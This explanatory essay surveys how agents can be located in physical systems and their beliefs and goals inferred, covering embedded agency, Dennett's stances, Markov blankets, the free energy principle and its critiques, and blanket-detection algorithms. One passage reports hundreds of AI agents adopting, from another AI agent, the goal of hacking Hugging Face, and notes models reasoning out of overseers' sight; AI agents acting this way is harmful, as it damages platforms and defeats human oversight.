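# Finding agents in the physical world and reading off their beliefs, goals and plans

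## The question: where are the agents, and what is inside them?

An agent, in the loose sense common to biology, economics and computer science, is a system that takes in information and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People apply the word to animals, firms, robots and chess programs, usually without explaining how they identified an agent or how they know its goals. The problem of identifying agents is to find any agents in a system and work out their goals from a description that doesn't mention beliefs or goals, such as the positions of the system's molecules or the weights of a neural network.

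In *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem*, John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, imagines that biologists have a complete physical model of *E. coli*, covering every gene, reaction, membrane and motor, and that it correctly predicts every experiment they run. Biologists also say that the bacterium gathers information about its surroundings, processes it, and makes decisions that roughly maximise its fitness in the environment where it evolved. If both descriptions are right, the physics ought to contain the bacterium's model of the world and its utility function, a score for outcomes that its decisions tend to raise. Wentworth asks which equations one would solve to find them. A computational biology professor he used to work with replied that this was "the entire problem of biology".

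Wentworth asks the same question about other systems. Given all the price and transaction data from the world's financial markets, what do the markets implicitly believe about how the economy works, and what do the traders want? Given a map of every connection in a person's brain and the dynamics of every cell type, what does that person believe and want? Given every parameter of a trained generative adversarial network (a pair of neural networks, where one learns to produce data that the other cannot distinguish from real data), what probabilistic model of the data has it learned?

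*E. coli*'s search for food shows how wide the gap is. Wentworth gave a simplified account in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. At the scale of a single cell, measurements of a sugar gradient are extremely noisy, so the cell has to track the concentration over time. Sensor molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they meet sugar and lose them at a steady rate. A further adjustment returns the number of phosphate groups to its baseline if the concentration stays high, so the number remains up only while sugar is increasing. The cell keeps swimming while the number is up, and when it drops, the cell stops, tumbles and heads off in a random direction. This behavior is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube.

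Each step is ordinary chemistry. One could call the phosphate count a belief that sugar is increasing and call sugar the goal, but the goal could also be a high phosphate count or more offspring, and the chemical description doesn't determine which. Biologists supply that interpretation themselves. Their equations describe a dynamical system with some feedback loops. Wentworth compares the larger models of this kind to the inside of a neural network, because a computer can run them but a person looking at them understands very little.

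A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that the word "approximates" was misleadingly loose, since nobody should describe a single neuron as doing Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities correctly on new evidence), even roughly. The same critic had argued that observed behaviour cannot fix a utility function, because one never observes what the system would have done in other circumstances. Wentworth answered that this treats the system as a black box. Someone who knows the internal workings can derive the unobserved behaviour, and can test a hypothesis such as "it prefers to travel in circles" by examining what the system computes with its internal notion of travelling in circles. This answers the worry about unobserved behaviour well, but it assumes that someone can find that internal notion, and finding such things is most of the original problem.

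### Why textbook models avoid the question

Standard models of decision-making assume that the agent has already been identified. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the learner and decision maker and the environment as everything outside it. At each time step the agent receives a state and selects an action; one step later it receives a numerical reward and a new state. Under the chapter's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors, a person's muscles and the machinery that computes the reward, even when that machinery is inside the body. In practice the modeller sets the boundary by choosing the states, actions and rewards. In one exercise about driving, the driver's actions could be movements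 of the wheel and pedals, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. Students must then consider whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, has the same division built into its notation. It gives weight to possible environments according to the sum

$$\sum_{q:\;U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

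where $q$ is a program that might be the environment, $U$ is a universal computer that runs it, the $a$'s are the agent's actions, and the $o$'s and $r$'s are the observations and rewards that come back. The length of the program is $\ell(q)$, so shorter programs weigh more. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights. The agent affects $q$ only through the list of actions and is never part of it. Nor could it be, since every $q$ is a computer program and AIXI itself is uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) draws out the consequence: if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is missing from the candidates that the first one considers, and proofs that rely on its presence no longer apply.

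In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents "dualistic" and illustrate them with Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller. They contrast him with Emmy, an *embedded* agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Embedded agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and have parts that resemble the parts of everything around them. Without well-defined channels, Emmy is hard to locate. If a second robot runs her code and has had the same experiences, her decision controls one robot or two, depending on where one draws the line around her.

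Demski and Garrabrant mostly ask how Emmy should reason. Finding her from the outside is a different problem, and *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* distinguishes the two. Normative work looks for the principles of an ideal agent. Descriptive work starts from agents that already exist and has to derive their actions, observations and boundaries from lower-level facts, because a physical description does not specify them.

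*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build the textbook arrangement out of a world's own material. It considers worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white according to its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The paper designates regions of such a world as an agent's inputs, outputs and internal state. It then proves that if the inputs are exactly the surroundings on which the internal state's next steps depend, the whole is equivalent to an agent acting on an environment it only partly observes. An embedded agent can therefore have clean channels to its environment. But the proof starts from regions that someone has already chosen and doesn't show how to find them. In these worlds every finite patch, even one of blank cells,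 has a surrounding boundary of this sort, so having a boundary is no sign of agency.

### Locating an agent and reading off its parts

Wentworth's question therefore contains two separate tasks, finding where the agent is and finding what it believes and wants. A police helicopter crew can watch the outline of the car and driver for an hour without knowing where the driver is going. A passenger who has heard the whole plan knows the destination and what the driver believes about the traffic, but still could not say whether the agent ends at the brain, the hands or the tyres.

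Some terms recur in all work on these tasks. The *environment* is everything in the modelled world that is not the agent. The *boundary* is the physical or statistical line between the two, which the agent's inputs and outputs cross. A *policy* is the rule that determines a system's actions from its inputs and internal state. A *world model* is an internal part that represents the environment and can be used to predict it. A *goal* is what the agent's actions aim at, and researchers often write it as a utility or reward function that scores outcomes. A *planner* is an internal part that takes a goal and a world model and returns an action or a plan.

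Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes most of these down precisely. The world is in some hidden state $z$, which the agent cannot see; it receives an observation $x$ and takes an action $a$. Its world model has two components, $p(x \mid z)$ for which states produce which observations and $T(z \mid z', a)$ for how actions turn one state into another. Its belief $q_t$ is a probability distribution over the hidden state at time $t$, and an ideal agent revises it by

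$$q_t(z)\;\propto\;p(x_t\mid z)\sum_{z'}T(z\mid z',a_{t-1})\,q_{t-1}(z').$$

The sum uses the model of the last action's effects to predict the current state from the old belief. The factor in front then gives more weight to states that better explain the new observation. To plan, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility over whole histories, as computed with its own world model, which may be wrong. Levine's example is a pizza-delivery drone, which could deliver a bomb if it had a different goal. It could also have the right goal but leave the pizza in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

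A system can have a policy without a world model or a planner. For example, a cell could implement the policy "swim while the phosphate count is up, otherwise tumble" with a two-line table. Whether the cell also contains a world model or a planner is a separate question about its internal structure. However, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* sets out a conjecture that systems able to steer far-away parts of the world very likely contain both a world model and a search process.

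Goals do not always fit into a single utility function. A market need not have one even if nobody can extract free money from it, although certain theorems in economics seem to imply that such a market must maximise one. Wentworth came across this known result while looking for a market's utility function, and explained it on AXRP with two stocks. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later 150 of each. Whether they will then swap the shares at one for one or two for one can depend on the trades in between, because those trades determined which traders became rich. A utility function over the market's total holdings cannot represent this dependence on past trades.

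### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached beliefs and desires through prediction. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) imagines someone playing against a chess computer who wants to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would use the laws of nature to calculate how the machine's physical state changes until it produces a move. This would work in principle, and it is the only way to predict a breakdown, but it would take an absurd amount of work. From the *design stance*, the player would study the program and assume that every part works as designed. Dennett thought the best machines of 1971 were already too complex for that, even for their designers. That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which the player treats the machine as rational, credits it with information about the board and a desire for checkmate, and works out the best move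 for something with those beliefs and that desire.

Dennett admits that this is circular, since what we can infer about a creature's desires from its behaviour depends on what we take it to believe, and vice versa. He starts from what the creature needs to survive and assumes that natural selection has designed it well. This works reasonably well for a bacterium. For a trained AI system, the nearest equivalent is the reward its developers used in training, but Levine notes that such systems often do not adopt that reward as their goal, especially in environments unlike those they were trained in.

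Under Dennett's 1971 definition, a system is intentional if someone can predict it by ascribing beliefs to it, whether or not it really has them. His later position, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises at length, is more realist. It holds that the behaviour contains an objective pattern, and that anyone who ignores this pattern misses something true. He distinguishes this from the stronger claim that a matching pattern inside the head produces the behaviour, so a person can accept the first claim and still doubt the second.

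This matters for Wentworth's question because he wants to find the parts inside an agent. A thermostat's insides do little to determine what its "beliefs" are about. One can say that it believes the room is too cold, but if the same mechanism is connected to a water tank or a train, the "belief" is about water or speed, though nothing inside has changed. Dennett argues that such substitutions get harder as a system gains more senses and more ways to act, because its internal organisation then fits one kind of environment and few others. He sees no point in that progression at which real representation begins.

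### Four conditions for agency

Dennett's test is lenient, and others have wanted a stricter one. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require a system to be an individual distinct from its surroundings, to be the active source of its interaction with them, and to regulate this interaction by some norm of its own. They consider these conditions necessary and jointly sufficient, and apply them to five cases.

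| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the cell benefits | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Being the source of one's actions turned out to be the awkward condition. An obvious criterion is that the agent supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is surely acting. Statistical measures of influence do no better, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off one look alike for almost the whole descent. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on something weaker. They write the system's state $S$ and the environment's state $E$ as two coupled equations,

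$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),$$

in which $Q$ stands for all the conditions that shape the coupling. So far neither side is special. The asymmetry comes from a further equation, $\Delta p = H_T(S)$, by which the system, during some interval $T$, changes a subset $p$ of those conditions. The diver's leg muscles do this once, at the edge, and gravity does the rest.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, restate the account as four conditions that many readers will find easier to apply: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They also argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on choices an observer makes. The restatement drops a requirement that matters to Barandiaran and colleagues, that the boundary and the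 norm come from the system itself, as they do in a cell that builds its own membrane and dies if its chemistry fails. If an observer has to draw the boundary, they argue, something must first mark off the observer, and so on without end. A thermostat can pass the four-part test on a suitable reading, but it fails the original test because someone else chose its target temperature. An ordinary robot fails for the same reason.

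### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Here, what a machine's goal is matters more than whether the goal is its own in Barandiaran's sense, since Levine's drone with the bomb is dangerous wherever its goal came from. To check for a dangerous goal, people need to know which system to check and have some way to find its goal. According to *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, the hope behind the descriptive work is that if researchers could identify a network's goals and world model from its weights, they could probably tell whether it was aligned, and might even edit its goals directly.

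Current practice falls short of finding agents and reading off their beliefs, goals and plans. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Levine points out that this goal came from another AI agent, not from a human, so inspecting any one of them beforehand might have found no sign of it. Investigators reconstructed the episode from transcripts in which the agents reasoned in readable text, but newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

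Researchers have looked for better evidence in several ways. Some look for statistical separation, in particular for Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that make the inside of a system independent of the outside once their values are known. They have also searched recorded data for agents. Others ask whether a goal best explains what a system does, whether its internal states change as beliefs should, or which computations it carries out. Experimenters change a system's surroundings to see whether it adapts. Other researchers prove theorems about what any sufficiently competent system must contain, or inspect trained networks directly. All of them must deal with the argument that any answer depends on the observer, and with AI products in which it is unclear whether the agent is the network, the program around it or a group of copies.

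## Statistical boundaries: the theory of Markov blankets

A boundary that serves for cells, firms and simulated worlds alike cannot be a visible skin. The usual candidate is a statistical one, the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named in 1988. Write $\mu$ for the variables inside, $\eta$ for those outside and $b$ for those in between. Then $b$ is a Markov blanket if

$$p(\mu,\eta\mid b)=p(\mu\mid b)\,p(\eta\mid b).$$

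The inside and the outside may still be strongly correlated. The formula only requires that someone who already knows $b$ learns nothing more about one side from looking at the other.

Blankets are easiest to find in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. The smallest blanket around a variable consists of its parents (the variables with an arrow into it), its children and the children's other parents. Leaving out the other parents would break the independence. For example, rain and a sprinkler can both wet a pavement. If we know that the pavement is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely, so a blanket around "rain" that includes the pavement must also include the sprinkler.

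### One chain, many blankets

Suppose five people, A to E, pass a yes-or-no message down a line, and each listener mishears it one time in ten. E's version then agrees with A's about 70 per cent of the time, so the two ends of the line are correlated. But once somebody knows what C heard, A's version is no further help: E agrees with C 82 per cent of the time, whatever A said. In symbols,

$$p(A,B,D,E\mid C)=\frac{p(A)\,p(B\mid A)\,p(C\mid B)}{p(C)}\;p(D\mid C)\,p(E\mid D)=p(A,B\mid C)\,p(D,E\mid C).$$

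So C alone is a blanket between A and B on one side and D and E on the other. B and D together are a blanket around C, with A and E outside. B alone separates A from C, D and E. Including splits that put more people in the blanket than necessary, there are 18 ways to divide this line into two sides and a blanket, or 36 if we also choose which side to call the inside. The definition gives no reason to prefer any of them. It is also symmetric, so it doesn't determine whether A and B are the agent and D and E its environment, or the reverse.

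Larger systems can also be divided by Markov blankets in more than one way. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark points out that a single variable can be inside many blankets and that blankets nest within larger blankets. Algorithms that search data for blankets therefore need another criterion for choosing among them.

### From a boundary to beliefs

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, built a theory of life and mind, the free energy principle, on Markov blankets. According to the theory, if a system has a Markov blanket, its internal states will appear to encode beliefs about what lies outside. If so, finding the blanket would give both the agent's boundary and a way to read its beliefs. Friston argued for the claim about beliefs in *Life as We Know It* (2013), and Biehl, Pollock and Kanai reconstruct his argument step by step in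 *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021).

Friston divides the blanket into sensory states $s$ and active states $a$. In *E. coli*, the sugar receptors would be sensory and the motors that drive its swimming would be active. The whole system obeys four coupled equations,

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{d\mu}{dt}&=f_\mu(\mu,a,s)+\omega_\mu,&\qquad \frac{da}{dt}&=f_a(\mu,a,s)+\omega_a,\\ \frac{ds}{dt}&=f_s(a,s,\eta)+\omega_s,&\qquad \frac{d\eta}{dt}&=f_\eta(a,s,\eta)+\omega_\eta,\end{aligned}$$

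where each $f$ gives the predictable part of the change and each $\omega$ is random noise. The internal states $\mu$ are absent from the equations for $\eta$ and $s$, and the external states $\eta$ are absent from those for $a$ and $\mu$. Inside and outside can thus affect each other only through the blanket.

Friston also assumes that the system settles into a statistical steady state, in which each configuration has a fixed long-run probability $p^*$. One can then write the motion as $f=(\Gamma+R)\nabla\ln p^*$. The matrix $\Gamma$ describes the noise, and the term containing it is a drift towards more probable configurations. The term containing $R$ is a flow that circulates among configurations. For the internal states, Friston keeps only the slope of $\ln p^*$ along their own directions, and he does the same for the active states.

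Beliefs come in next. Let $q(\eta\mid\mu)$ be a probability distribution over external states that depends only on the internal state. This is the candidate belief, and its free energy is

$$F(s,a,\mu)=-\ln p^*(s,a,\mu)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\eta\mid\mu)\,\big\|\,p^*(\eta\mid s,a,\mu)\big].$$

The logarithm measures surprise and is large when the blanket and the interior are in an improbable configuration. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the candidate belief is from the true distribution of external states, and is zero only when the two are identical. Friston's "free energy lemma" states that there is a $q$ for which the internal and active states move downhill on $F$. But the slope of the surprise term already accounts for all of this motion, so the slope of the divergence must be zero. Friston infers that the divergence is at its minimum and that $q$ equals the true distribution,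 so the internal states "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

### Where the argument fails

The first problem is that "blanket" has two definitions. Friston's 2013 paper defines it by the terms missing from the equations of motion. Later papers define it by independence in the steady state, $p^*(\eta,\mu\mid s,a)=p^*(\eta\mid s,a)\,p^*(\mu\mid s,a)$, and at least one of them claims that the missing terms guarantee this independence. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither condition implies the other. In one of their examples, with four variables, inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, yet a correlation of about 0.15 remains between them given $s$ and $a$. It remains because $s$ and $a$ are values at a single instant, which don't record the earlier blanket states that affected both sides. In a converse example, inside and outside act on each other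 directly, but the effects cancel, so the two are independent given $s$ and $a$.

Keeping only the slope along a state's own direction is also wrong in general, because it drops the circulation between different sets of states, for example between the senses and the interior. At least one later paper assumes that this circulation is zero. Together with the missing terms, this assumption removes the direct influence of the senses on the interior and of the actions on the outside world. The four sets of states then form a line, $\eta$–$s$–$a$–$\mu$, in which the senses are connected to the interior only through the actions, so it is hard to see how $s$ still works as a sense organ.

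The lemma also fails. Biehl and colleagues construct systems that satisfy both blanket conditions but for which no suitable $q(\eta\mid\mu)$ exists. Letting $q$ depend on $s$ and $a$ too would make the lemma trivial, because $q$ could then be set equal to the true distribution by definition. Even when a suitable $q$ exists, it need not be accurate. If the divergence has zero gradient with respect to $a$ and $\mu$ everywhere, it is constant in those variables, but the constant can be any size. In one family of examples, the gap between the "belief" and the truth can be made arbitrarily large.

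Newer versions of the theory avoid these counterexamples by assigning the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket, $\bar\mu(s,a)=\arg\max_\mu p^*(\mu\mid s,a)$, instead of to the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept this but regard it as a different theory. Their remaining worry is that $\bar\mu$ is a function of $s$ and $a$, so whatever it encodes about the outside is already in the blanket. The actual internal state may differ from $\bar\mu$, and it cannot predict the outside any better than the blanket does. This makes it unclear why the beliefs should be attributed to the agent's internal states rather than to its blanket. Their critique does not apply to the many models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start, but those models do not help to find an agent.

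*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) lists the requirements of the belief reading as Friston and colleagues restated it in 2023. The system must have a steady state, its inside and outside must be independent given the blanket, and there must be a smooth map between the average internal state and the average external state that go with each state of the blanket. The last requirement is weak. A brick wall in the sun could meet it, though few people would say that the wall believes anything about the weather. Each surface temperature goes with an average air temperature and an average core temperature, and if both rise smoothly with the surface temperature, either can be converted into the other.

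Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, draw a useful distinction between *being* a model and *having* one. One can describe a Watt governor, the device with spinning weights that regulates a steam engine, as performing inference. They think it is better to say that the governor is a model of its environment from an observer's point of view. Saying that a system has a model is a stronger hypothesis, which can be justified if it leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made otherwise. Another way to be stricter is to use interpretation maps, which require the ascribed beliefs to update consistently.

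### Tools or real edges

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, argues that the literature uses one term for two things, which is a more basic objection than one about the mathematics. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a statistical model that helps a scientist simplify calculations. A "Friston blanket" is meant to be a boundary in the world itself, such as the surface of a cell. The paper argues that the long success of Pearl blankets in statistics is no evidence that Friston blankets exist.

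Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is a simulation in Friston's 2013 paper of a "primordial soup" of particles that interact through short-range mechanical and electrochemical forces. At the end of the run, Friston tabulates which particles affect which electrochemically and treats the table as a network. He takes the eight most densely connected nodes as the inside and computes their blanket from their parents, children and co-parents. When plotted, the blanket particles surround the inside like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because when forces are short-range and particles are closely packed, the particles that interact with a clump will be the ones next to it. They also see no justification for leaving the mechanical forces out of the table, or for deciding beforehand how much of the soup should count as internal.

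The knee-jerk reflex shows what can go wrong without such simple geometry. A doctor who intends to test the reflex strikes the patient's knee with a hammer, which activates neurons in the spinal cord. The patient's own intention can activate the same neurons through a command from the cortex. The neurons move the leg, as could a kick from a passer-by. If the cortical command is the inside, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is their other parent, so the hammer belongs to the patient's blanket. Friston's rule classes blanket variables that depend on the outside as sensory. The hammer depends on the doctor's intention, so it counts as one of the patient's sense organs. Taking the spinal neurons as the inside doesn't help, because the hammer and the patient's cortex then both enter the blanket as parents, and the passer-by's kick enters as a co-parent of the movement. A finer-grained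 network would put the tendon and the muscle between the hammer and the neurons, but that would only move the problem, because one can always find a cause closer to the neurons than the last.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021) drew 35 published commentaries. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replied that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object in two settings, static inference and systems that change over time. He compared them to the number 1, which is the same number in the naturals, where no number lies between it and 2, and in the reals, where infinitely many do. He also argued that the free energy principle is physics, not metaphysics, that all physical models are useful fictions, and that a blanket is a tool for modelling where a system's boundary lies. Friston (2022), in *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, organised his reply around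 three questions: whether the two kinds of blanket differ, whether the theory uses blankets to say what exists, and whether any one blanket is privileged.

Ramstead's mathematical point works for versions of the theory that define blankets by independence. It does not defend the definition by missing terms, which Biehl's counterexamples show to be a separate condition. In his philosophical point, he concedes much to the critics, because if a blanket is a modelling tool, finding one shows that a certain model fits but leaves open where the agent really ends. Seth and colleagues prefer a continuum between the two readings, in which researchers make a stronger claim about reality as they add to a blanket model, for instance, the processes by which a cell produces its own boundary. That seems right, though much of the support for the stronger claim then comes from the added biology. The five-person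 chain shows that the bare definition cannot single out a privileged blanket. According to Pearson, Friston suggested in 2013 that living things have blankets of minimum entropy whose constituents change slowly.

### Flames, cells and leaky boundaries

Many things that look like agents, or at least individuals, don't keep a fixed boundary. A candle flame has a recognisable shape but no lasting parts. A living cell replaces the molecules of its membrane, so a blanket made of particular molecules would soon drift apart. If the blanket is made of places instead, a cell that swims away leaves it behind, and if the cell might swim left or right, no single list of places surrounds it in both futures. A variable such as "the state of the membrane, wherever it is now" would follow the cell, but defining it requires already being able to track the cell, so the blanket is no longer what locates it.

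In a 2021 paper on what they called the Markov blanket trick, Raja and colleagues used unstable boundaries of this kind to argue that the free energy principle does not cover some interesting systems, because it applies only to systems with blankets and these have none. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, accepts the logic but rejects the premise that some systems lack blankets. He cites a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel about "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. The proof uses a blanket index that measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket and is zero for a strict one. It shows that the index tends to zero as the number of variables grows. On this account, essentially every large system has a blanket. Ramstead thinks soft blankets, which allow for turnover of material, may also cover cases like the flame.

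Aguilera and colleagues (2022), however, found that blankets are not generic in weakly coupled linear systems with random noise, and that they require sparse connections. If Ramstead is right, the theory covers flames but also nearly everything else, so having a blanket cannot distinguish agents from other things.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, also allows for leaks, but measures them. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* splits the state of the world at each time step into an environment $E$, a passive boundary $P$ that carries influence inwards, an active boundary $A$ that carries it outwards, and an interior, or viscera, $V$. "Infiltration" is the information that $E_t$ provides about the next interior and active boundary, $(V_{t+1},A_{t+1})$, beyond what $(V_t,A_t,P_t)$ already provides, aggregated over time. "Exfiltration" is the same quantity in the outward direction. Critch requires a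 living system to keep these leaks small. Its interior and boundary must also together make decisions that preserve the whole arrangement, including their own role in making decisions, which excludes many things that have surfaces. He supposes that organisms persist because they keep themselves functioning as decision-makers, whereas Friston holds that they persist because they minimise surprise. Critch's purpose is AI alignment, and he lists eight problems that he thinks a good definition of boundaries would help with, including confining an AI system to approved output channels and building one that accepts correction. He hopes that AI systems could learn to respect the boundaries of people and of humanity as a whole. A boundary can be crossed without being violated, as when two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, each by its own decision rule. One difficulty is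 that the leaks depend on which histories one averages over, so a boundary that nothing ever attacks can look perfect.

### A test on chemical spots

Most of this debate concerns proofs and thought experiments, but Pearson ran a direct test on a simulated chemical system, the Gray–Scott model, in which one substance consumes another to make more of itself. Under certain conditions, the model forms round spots that grow, divide, compete for the substance they consume, and die. These spots are about as lifelike as anything a two-equation model can produce, and all their interactions are local, so they should have Markov blankets if any simple system does.

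Pearson took 96,315 snapshots of individual spots and measured the average concentrations in each spot's core and in a ring just outside it, along with the flow of both chemicals across its edge. If the flow is a blanket, the core and ring should be independent once the flow is known. Before Pearson took account of the flow, they shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.4 bits). Afterwards they shared 0.130 nats, 73 per cent more. As with the wet pavement, the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so once it is known, each side helps predict the other. The concentrations at the edge worked somewhat better as a blanket, but reduced the dependence by only 19 per cent.

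A thick enough boundary did work. Pearson supplemented the flow with a summary of the chemicals in a band around each spot, whose radius is about 21 pixels, and then measured the dependence between the core and the region beyond the band. As a control, Pearson applied the same procedure to disks placed where there was no spot.

| Width of band (pixels) | Dependence for empty disks (nats) | Dependence for spots (nats) |
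|---|---|---|
| 0 (flow only) | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 16 | −0.008 | 0.032 |
| 24 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| 40 | −0.006 | 0.004 |

Values at or below zero are noise in the estimate. A band about one radius thick screens off a spot from the rest of the world, and a thinner band does the same for an empty patch, so the organism-like spot is, if anything, harder to screen off than the empty patch beside it.

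The test used only a few summary numbers for the boundary, and a complete description of the edge might screen better. It also looked at single instants in a system without noise, whereas Friston's theory assumes noise. Still, these limits do not easily explain the result of the control. A free energy that behaved as expected would not have shown that the spots hold beliefs either. Pearson computed one that behaves much as one might hope, rising as a spot approaches division and falling when it divides. But a crude measure of how far a spot's profile departs from that of the average spot gives nearly the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. The chemistry follows its two equations either way, and neither contains a quantity for the inside, the outside or the flow between them.

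Some supporters of the free energy principle have nevertheless treated blankets as a mark of agency. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Kirchhoff and others which suggests that anything with a Markov blanket can be thought of as an agent, perhaps a rudimentary one, that optimises the evidence for its own existence. *A Matter of Time* (2026) uses blankets in a theory of agency but denies that having one makes a system alive or an agent. It treats the blanket as a redescription of an organisation that one has to identify by other means. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) identifies a cup's wall, rim and handle as its blanket. A stone has a blanket too, since heat and knocks reach its middle only through its outer layers. If a thick enough outer layer counts as the blanket, the definition fits a stone as well as it fits a bacterium.

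## Searching recorded data for agents

We can use the definition of a Markov blanket to test a proposed boundary, but we still need a way to propose one. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts $2^n-2$ ways to split $n$ recorded variables into a system and an environment. Twenty variables can be split in more than a million ways, and the number is larger if some variables can form a boundary or if the boundary can move. Most work on the free energy principle avoids this search by assuming that the blanket's location is known.

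### Labels that move

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that looks for Markov blankets in recorded data. The algorithm takes measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse, and labels each element at every moment as object, boundary or environment. Because the labels can change, the algorithm can follow an object that travels through a stationary medium or swaps material with its surroundings. But an element must spend some time as part of the boundary before it can change from environment to object.

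The algorithm also summarises all the elements that share a label with a few large-scale variables. Write $\eta$ for those of the environment, $b$ for those of the boundary and $\mu$ for those of the object. From one time step to the next they follow

$$\begin{pmatrix}\eta'\\ b'\\ \mu'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A_{\eta\eta}&A_{\eta b}&0\\A_{b\eta}&A_{bb}&A_{b\mu}\\0&A_{\mu b}&A_{\mu\mu}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\eta\\ b\\ \mu\end{pmatrix}+\text{constant}+\text{noise}.$$

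The two zeros make the boundary a blanket, since the environment and the object can influence each other only through the boundary. Each element's measurements depend only on the variables for its current label.

The labels and the large-scale variables are both unknown at the start, but either would be fairly easy to estimate from the other. Beck and Ramstead therefore use variational Bayesian expectation maximisation, which calculates how probable each label is for each element given the current estimate of the large-scale variables, re-estimates those variables given the labels, updates the matrix and the other parameters, and repeats. These steps are meant to raise a score, a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, which penalises models more complicated than the data warrant. Different starting points lead to different labellings, so Beck and Ramstead ran each test at least ten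 times and kept the labelling with the best score. The algorithm thus favours whichever of a system's blankets gives the simplest account of the whole system. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that this preference for simplicity has to come from outside the free energy principle.

One of their tests used a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method, which looks for a fixed blanket in the forces between the balls, always picked an object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the hanging ones as the environment. Balls belonged to the boundary only at the instant of a collision, so it was empty most of the time. In the next most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, a ball swinging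 on one side was the object, and a ball swinging on the other side was the environment. Both solutions match ways people see the toy, but in the second, whether a swinging ball is labelled object or environment depends only on which side it is on.

For the burning fuse, Beck and Ramstead used data on the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along the fuse, from 200 simulated flames. The best-scoring solution marked the burning zone as the object, with a boundary at its front and back edges, and the object disappeared when a flame went out. This is a good answer to the objection that flames have no blankets. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burnt stretch behind the flame as the object. Even in the best solution, the object's own variables tracked the release of heat, while the environment's variables tracked the flame's position, so reading the object's beliefs from its own variables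 would have missed where the flame was.

The Lorenz attractor has only one element, a point that circles chaotically around one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near the left lobe, "environment" near the right one and "boundary" as it crossed between them. These labels sensibly divide the motion into phases, but they don't separate an object from its environment, because the system contains nothing besides the point.

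The simulated cell came from Particle Lenia, an artificial-life program in which particles attract or repel one another depending on the distance between them. A random soup of particles gathers into a nucleus inside a membrane, and the membrane later grows rotating arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm up to eleven objects, and it used five: the disordered soup, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. These include the parts a person would point to. But the algorithm treated the membrane as a different object once its arms grew, and the nucleus as a different object once it tightened, whereas a biologist would say that the same membrane and nucleus had changed.

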